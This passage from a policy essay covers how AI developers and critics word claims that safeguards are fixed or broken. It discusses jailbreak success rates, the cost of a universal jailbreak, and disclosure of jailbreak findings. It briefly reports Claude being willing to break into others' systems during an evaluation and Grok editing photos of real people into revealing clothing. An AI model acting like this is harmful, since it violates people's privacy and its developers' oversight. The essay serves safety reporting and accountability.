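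That rule covers what a developer tells the Commission when asked. Announcements to the public fall under older consumer law. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans commercial claims that are likely to deceive the average consumer and affect a purchase, "even if the information is factually correct". X's wording about "the Grok account", for example, could be factually correct and still deceive consumers. National authorities can also require a company to produce evidence for its factual claims.

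### Investors and vague boasts

A developer whose shares trade on a stock exchange also has duties to investors. Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have long been listed, and Anthropic joined them in November 2026. Rule 10b-5 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) prohibits making "any untrue statement of a material fact" in connection with buying or selling shares, or leaving out a fact needed to keep a statement from being misleading. Investors who sue under the rule must show that the company knew the statement was false or was extremely reckless about it, and that they lost money as a result.

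The standard is stricter for the documents a company files when it first sells shares to the public. Investors who bought those shares can sue over an important false statement without proving that the company intended to deceive them. Anthropic's statement about its acceleration threshold appeared in such a filing, where it carried more legal risk than it would have in a blog post, so the company had a strong financial reason to get it right.

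Companies often answer such lawsuits by arguing that the statement was puffery, a boast so vague or exaggerated that no sensible person would rely on it as fact. An American appeals court accepted this defence for the pizza slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." The FTC generally doesn't pursue "obviously exaggerated or puffing representations", and EU law similarly allows exaggerations that nobody is meant to take literally.

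The defence partly worked for SolarWinds, a software company whose product Russian hackers had used to get into many American organisations. The SEC sued it in 2023 for misleading investors about its security. In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed the claims based on press releases, blog posts and podcasts, many of which contained general boasts about the company's commitment to security. He let a claim proceed over the "Security Statement" on the company's website, which described specific practices such as password rules and limits on employees' access. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether that statement was fraudulent.

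The puffery defence can reward a developer for publishing a less useful claim. When Anthropic wrote that its safeguards had cut the success rate of browser attacks from 7.6% to 1.4%, it gave a plaintiff two numbers to check. The phrase "a new standard in robustness", from the same announcement, is much harder to prove false, so a cautious company lawyer would prefer it.

The incentive to make vague claims has limits. Courts and regulators read a boast in context, and can treat a vague word as a factual claim if the company surrounds it with technical details. "Safe" is also less obviously a boast than "better pizza", particularly from a company that publishes hundreds of pages of safety tests. Large customers may refuse to buy from a developer that won't give figures. But the law gives a company little reason to publish figures instead of a vague word when it has a poor result to hide.

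### How regulators reopen a vehicle recall

When a car in the United States has a safety defect, the manufacturer must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) which vehicles are affected and how it will repair them. If the announced repair seems not to work, NHTSA can open a "recall query" to investigate it, and can order the manufacturer to do more.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, did too little to keep drivers paying attention. Tesla didn't agree with the analysis by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), but sent the cars a software update with more prominent warnings and stricter checks. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a recall query after hearing of crashes in updated cars and testing some of the cars itself. It was also concerned that drivers had to opt in to part of the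 remedy and could easily turn it off. By May it had identified 20 crashes in cars with the update.

Those 20 crashes were a good reason to look more closely, but they don't show that the update failed, because a repair that prevented half of all Autopilot crashes would still leave many. The query was still open at the end of 2025, more than a year and a half after it began, so a legal power to reopen a case doesn't guarantee a quick answer.

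Waymo's driverless taxis had a narrower fault that was easier to count. In autumn 2025 they repeatedly drove past school buses in Austin, Texas, that had stopped to let children on or off. Waymo updated its software by 17 November and said the update had greatly improved the cars' behaviour, but the Austin school district reported that violations continued. In December Waymo formally recalled more than 3,000 vehicles, although they already had the update, and the district recorded further violations after that. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but can't order repairs, opened its own investigation in January 2026.

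Waymo said that nobody had been hurt and that its cars passed school buses correctly thousands of times a week. If so, about two dozen violations over several months could mean a very low failure rate. But the law requires every driver to stop, and the update had not made the cars do so reliably. Outsiders knew this because Austin's school buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles, so the district could count failures before and after the fix without Waymo's help.

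No such camera exists for private conversations with a chatbot, and CAISI has no power to order a second repair. The Canadian privacy commissioner obtained something like a recall query, but only because X and xAI agreed to send quarterly statistics on Grok's images. The European Commission has the closest legal equivalent. If its evaluation of a model raises a serious and well-founded concern about large-scale risk, it can require the developer to add safeguards, restrict the model's sale in the EU, or have the model withdrawn or recalled.

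## How should a claim that a mitigation works be worded?

The law can punish misleading claims but gives developers little help in wording honest ones. Climate scientists and intelligence analysts have worked on this problem for decades, because they also report uncertain judgements to readers who can't check the evidence.

### Scales for likelihood and confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments, uses one scale for likelihood and another for confidence. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines likelihood as a probability and gives each word on that scale a numerical range. Confidence is a judgement of how well the evidence supports a finding, from "very low" to "very high", and must not be treated as a probability. Authors rate the evidence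 as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, and explain how they reached their judgement.

A developer could use the same distinction. If it runs one known attack 3,000 times on a repaired model and the attack never works, it can say with high confidence that this attack is very unlikely to work next time. But it should have low confidence that a new attack would fail, because it hasn't tried one. A single word such as "mitigated" can't convey both judgements.

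US intelligence agencies follow Directive 203, published as *Analytic Standards* (2015) by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them. The directive's scale also has seven steps, but the numbers differ.

| Word | IPCC | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain / almost certain | 99–100% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
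| About as likely as not / roughly even chance | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely / almost no chance | 0–1% | 1–5% |

In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that catastrophic harm from known misalignment "is likely to be mitigated". On the IPCC's scale, "likely" allows up to a one in three chance that the harm isn't mitigated, and on the intelligence scale it allows up to 45%. Anthropic may have meant a much smaller chance.

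The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A reader of "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" could easily confuse the two. ODNI also requires analysts to separate evidence from assumptions and to say when a judgement differs from an earlier one. Where appropriate, they should list signs that would change their minds. Developers rarely list such signs when they announce a fix.

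The IPCC's guidance warns that a 10% chance of dying sounds worse than a 90% chance of surviving, and suggests giving both. A developer should likewise state the same result both ways, as "blocks 99% of attempts" and "lets through one attempt in 100."

### How readers understand the words

Official definitions don't help much if readers ignore them. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) describes an experiment in which 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois read 13 sentences based on an IPCC report and estimated what probabilities the probability words in them were meant to convey. Some got no help, some could click a button to open the official table of definitions, and the rest saw a numerical range printed beside each word.

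The IPCC defined "very likely" as above 90%, but a quarter of the study participants interpreted it as below 70%. Giving people the table of official definitions helped only a little, raising the share of their ranges that fell wholly within the official ones from 6.1% to 13.5%. Printing the official range in the sentence worked better. The share of best guesses outside that range fell from 53% to 41%, and the median interpretation of "very unlikely" fell from 33% to 17%, though it should have been below 10%. Readers also gave narrower estimates when the printed range was narrower.

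These were volunteers from one American university community, but the finding has held up elsewhere. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a later study with almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the words as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, most participants took "very likely" to mean about 70%, and printing the numbers doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme words. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues tested the intelligence scale on 924 people and also found that readers did better with the numbers in the text.

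All these experiments tested words for probability. Readers may make the opposite mistake with words such as "mitigated", as happened when Altman's "mitigate" became "fixed" in Keegan's headline. Defining "mitigated" in a glossary probably won't prevent misreadings, since people misread the probability words even with the official table one click away. But when Budescu's group changed the numerical range for each word to match how people already used it, the share of readings consistent with the definitions rose from 26% to about 40%. A developer should likewise choose a verb whose ordinary meaning matches its evidence, and put the number next to it.

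### Safety cases and reporting standards

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Britain began requiring safety cases from offshore oil operators after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some AI developers and outside researchers have begun exploring similar documents for their mitigations.

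A safety case for the Fable 5 repair might start with the claim that attackers can't use Amazon's technique to get useful help. That claim would depend on several smaller ones, namely that the classifier checks every request on every product, that it catches nearly all uses of the technique, and that the answers it misses are useless to an attacker. It would also depend on how Opus 4.8 responds to the blocked requests, which are sent to it. If any of these points lacked evidence, a reader could see where the argument failed.

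A safety case doesn't guarantee good evidence. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that its safety case was full of errors, partly because the people preparing it had assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway. A developer that writes a safety case after deciding to announce a fix could make the same mistake. As a partial remedy, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes that developers reporting to regulators should present the strongest arguments against their own conclusions.

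*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, drawn up in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, AI companies and elsewhere. A developer should state the exact version it tested, which safeguards were on, how many times it ran the test and how uncertain the result is. It should also state what result would have proved its conclusion wrong, and whether it wrote that down beforehand. Stating that result would have answered Stein-Perlman's complaint that OpenAI never explained what score would have changed its mind about o3.

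The first version of STREAM covers only benchmarks about chemical and biological weapons, and it measures how well a developer reports a test, not how good the test is. Outside researchers used it to compare the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* All three reports came out before STREAM, so the comparison can't show whether developers follow it.

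GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that developers report results on shared benchmarks, false positives, and how easily attackers can bypass each safeguard. It also recommends that developers explain how they reassess safeguards when new findings emerge, and report separately on each major way they offer a model, since the same model may have different protections in different products. This proposal comes closest to a reporting standard for claims that a problem has been fixed, but it covers only biological misuse and no developer has to follow it.

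*Evaluation Cards* (2026) adds the question of whether the developer ran any tests that it didn't report. Without an answer, a reader can't tell whether a good result came from the only test or was the best of several.

FAR.AI's minimal standard sets a level of performance instead of rules for reporting. Other developers already defend against every attack it covers. FAR.AI tests models itself and publishes a ranking, so a developer can't avoid the comparison by saying nothing.

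### A form with eight fields

None of these proposals was written for a short public announcement that a problem has been fixed. A developer could cover the essentials by filling in eight fields:

1. The problem: what the model did, and how often it did it before the repair.
2. The change: for example retraining, a new classifier, a new system prompt or the removal of a feature.
3. The scope: which behaviour, languages, versions and products the claim covers.
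4. The test: what the testers tried and how many times, counting separate scenarios as well as attempts.
5. The result: the failure rate before and after, with an interval.
6. The tester: who chose the attacks, who ran them, who graded the answers and who paid.
7. Known gaps and costs: what still gets through, and how many more harmless requests the product now blocks.
8. The date, and what would make the developer withdraw the claim.

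The developer should also write "not published" or "not tested" in any field it would otherwise leave blank, because a missing field is easy to overlook. The verb in the headline should be no stronger than the completed fields support.

| Wording | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| "We have changed…" | The developer has made the change but has no test results yet |
| "No longer reproduces" | The original failure has stopped, over enough runs to rule out luck |
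| "Reduced in our tests" | The same test before and after the repair, including variants that the developer did not use to build it |
| "Withstood outside attack" | Outsiders adapted their attacks to the repaired product and failed, with their hours or attempts stated |
| "Reduced in use" | Monitoring of real use before and after the repair |
| "Fixed" | The developer removed whatever made the harm possible, and checked every product |

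A developer is justified in saying "fixed" when it has removed a feature the harm depends on. If xAI had removed image editing from Grok's X account, chat window, app and website, it could have said it had fixed the problem of Grok undressing people in uploaded photos, because no prompt can make Grok use a tool it doesn't have. The company would still have had to say that old images might remain online.

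Developers can also use the word "fixed" for repairs to ordinary software around a model, if they have looked for other routes to the same flaw. They should apply it only to the part they repaired. After Anthropic suspended internet access for its internal evaluations, it could reasonably say that it had fixed the access, but not that it had fixed Claude's willingness to break into other people's systems.

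### Three claims rewritten

The table fills in the form for three announcements, using only what each company had made public in the announcement itself.

| Field | X on Grok's images | Altman on ChatGPT | Anthropic on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Grok edited photos of real people into revealing clothing; rate not published | "Serious mental health issues"; definition and rate not published | Amazon's technique made Fable 5 find software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one; previous success rate not published |
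| Change | "Technological measures"; details not published | "New tools"; details not published | A new safety classifier, with blocked requests sent to Opus 4.8 |
| Scope | "The Grok account"; other products not mentioned | Not published | The specific technique in Amazon's report |
| Test and runs | Not published | Not published | Number and choice of cases not published |
| Result | Not published | Not published | Over 99% blocked; interval not published |
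| Tester | Not published | Not published | Not published for the 99%; CAISI tested the safeguards in general |
| Gaps and costs | Not published | Remaining gaps not published | A few answers still get through; more harmless coding requests blocked, increase not published |
| Date and withdrawal | 14 January 2026; condition not published | October 2025; condition not published | 30 June 2026; condition not published |

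On this evidence, X could have written:

> We have changed the Grok account on X so that it should refuse to edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing. We have not published a test of this change, and this statement does not cover Grok's app or website.

Few people would have taken this to mean that the scandal was over. X could have improved the statement by running a test like Reuters' first one, which took only 55 prompts. If X wanted credit for the blocks on the app and website that xAI later described, it should have named those products and reported tests of each.

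Altman's post supported only a statement that OpenAI had changed ChatGPT and believed that it now handled mental health crises better. With the figures that OpenAI published about two weeks later, he could have written:

> In our tests on difficult mental health conversations, the share of GPT-5's answers that fell short of our standard dropped from 73% to 8%. We chose the conversations, and our automated graders marked the answers. We have not shown that fewer users are coming to harm.

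The full wording would also need to include the number of conversations and an interval. This claim is more impressive than "mitigate" because it describes a large measured improvement, but it is a weaker argument for relaxing ChatGPT's restrictions because readers would notice the remaining 8%. Once OpenAI made ChatGPT behave more like GPT-4o, it should have withdrawn the claim until it had new test results, because the old ones would no longer describe the product.

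Anthropic's original wording needs the least work:

> As of 30 June 2026, a new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases (number of cases and confidence interval not published). In the remaining cases, we judge the answers too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before (increase not published).

Anthropic could have added that it would withdraw the claim if the technique succeeded more than six times in 300 fresh attempts. If the true success rate were 1%, chance would produce that many successes only about 3% of the time. Anthropic could have filled in most of the blanks in an afternoon, assuming it kept the results behind its 99% figure.

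### Objections

Developers may worry that so much detail would help attackers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes three levels of disclosure to evaluators. At the lowest, a developer gives only a general list of its safety mechanisms. At the second, it adds figures on how well its filters work. At the highest, it also shares the filters' thresholds and the classifier's weights and training data, which could be very useful to an attacker. The claim form needs figures such as "three successes in 300 attempts" rather than those highest-level details, and an attacker could learn almost nothing from such figures about how to succeed.

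The field for known gaps is the exception, because a developer that admits its filter fails in Polish tells attackers which language to use. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and printing its statement in the report. In the public version, the developer could then state that a gap exists, how serious the independent body thinks it is, and when the developer will describe it.

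A company that reports its results carefully may look worse than one that boasts. When Anthropic published the 57.1% success rate for attacks on Opus 4.6, it gave journalists an alarming number that a more secretive rival would have withheld. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) acknowledges that developers may be reluctant to disclose stress tests that suggest their safeguards are inadequate. This is a serious problem, and better wording alone can't solve it.

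Outside testers can supply some of the figures that companies don't publish. FAR.AI, for example, ran the same attacks on four models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that attackers using FAR.AI's tools would need to spend only about $58 to find a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5, meaning one that worked in every area tested. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost over $14,000. Large customers could also insist on the form before they buy. They should treat "not published" as a bad sign, because otherwise companies will have a reason to leave fields blank.

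Readers skip qualifications. In the Illinois experiment, 41% of the best guesses were outside the official range even when the numbers were printed beside the words. A developer should put the scope and the result in the headline, so that only the supporting detail is left for the form. "New classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases" is much harder to shorten into something false than "Fable 5 is safe again, subject to the limitations below."

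A company's lawyers have a reason to prefer vague words, which they can defend as puffery, but a dated and limited claim is easier to defend than it looks. If someone invents a new jailbreak in August, "none of 300 attempts succeeded on 30 June" will still be true, while "safe" may not be. A company with poor results will probably still hide them unless a regulator or a customer demands them.

Sometimes a developer has to make an announcement before it finishes testing. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that the government restricted Fable 5 when Anthropic didn't immediately fix the jailbreak and disable the model. A company in that position can't wait weeks for thousands of test runs. On the first day, it can still publish the problem, the change, the scope and the date, write "not yet tested" in the other fields, and say when it will update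 them.

The OpenAI employee who called the new GPT-4o prompt a "first fix" was using roughly this kind of provisional wording, although the word "antidote" made the claim sound less provisional. Anthropic plans to start deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed how severe they are. It will need to describe those mitigations provisionally and should update the description when the results arrive, as Apache did when it raised the severity score of the second Log4j flaw.

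### Claims that a safeguard is broken

Critics who announce that a safeguard is broken should likewise name the product and version, give the number of attempts and successes, and say who judged the answers. Pliny the Liberator's screenshots, for example, did not show how often his technique worked.

A critic often needs less evidence than a developer, because one successful attack disproves a claim that nobody can get past a safeguard. But it doesn't disprove a claim that the safeguard blocks 99% of attempts, or show that the safeguard is useless. Describing an attack as having "got past the safeguard once", "worked in 40 of 50 attempts" or "worked on most requests about cyberattacks" is more useful than calling the safeguard "broken".

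The critic should also say what an attacker would gain. On Anthropic's draft severity scale, a jailbreak scores lower for capability gain if only a few of its many answers work and an expert has to pick them out. A critic who can't judge whether the answers would work could ask an expert to check a sample, or say that nobody has checked.

People can use the same term with different scopes. FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as cyberattacks. Anthropic's launch definition seems more demanding, because it requires that the user can treat the model as if it had no safeguards. A critic could therefore truthfully report a universal jailbreak of a model while its developer truthfully denied that one existed.

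FAR.AI mostly limits its claims well. It writes that the good results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are "not a certificate of safety", that it didn't test every attack, and that skilled attackers could probably find many more attacks that work. But it goes further than its evidence when it says all the weaknesses it found are fixable because defences against those kinds of attack already exist. Those defences may work well for one developer and badly for another, and FAR.AI would have to test the repaired models to find out.

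Critics sometimes have good reasons to leave fields blank. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (by Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, and co-authors) explains that looking for harmful answers breaks developers' usage rules, and that legal protections for security researchers may not clearly cover jailbreaks. Developers also dispute how serious a finding is and decide alone when to act on it. A researcher who fears losing an account, or who doesn't want to publish a working attack, can give the details to an independent tester and publish only the version, the counts and the tester's verdict.
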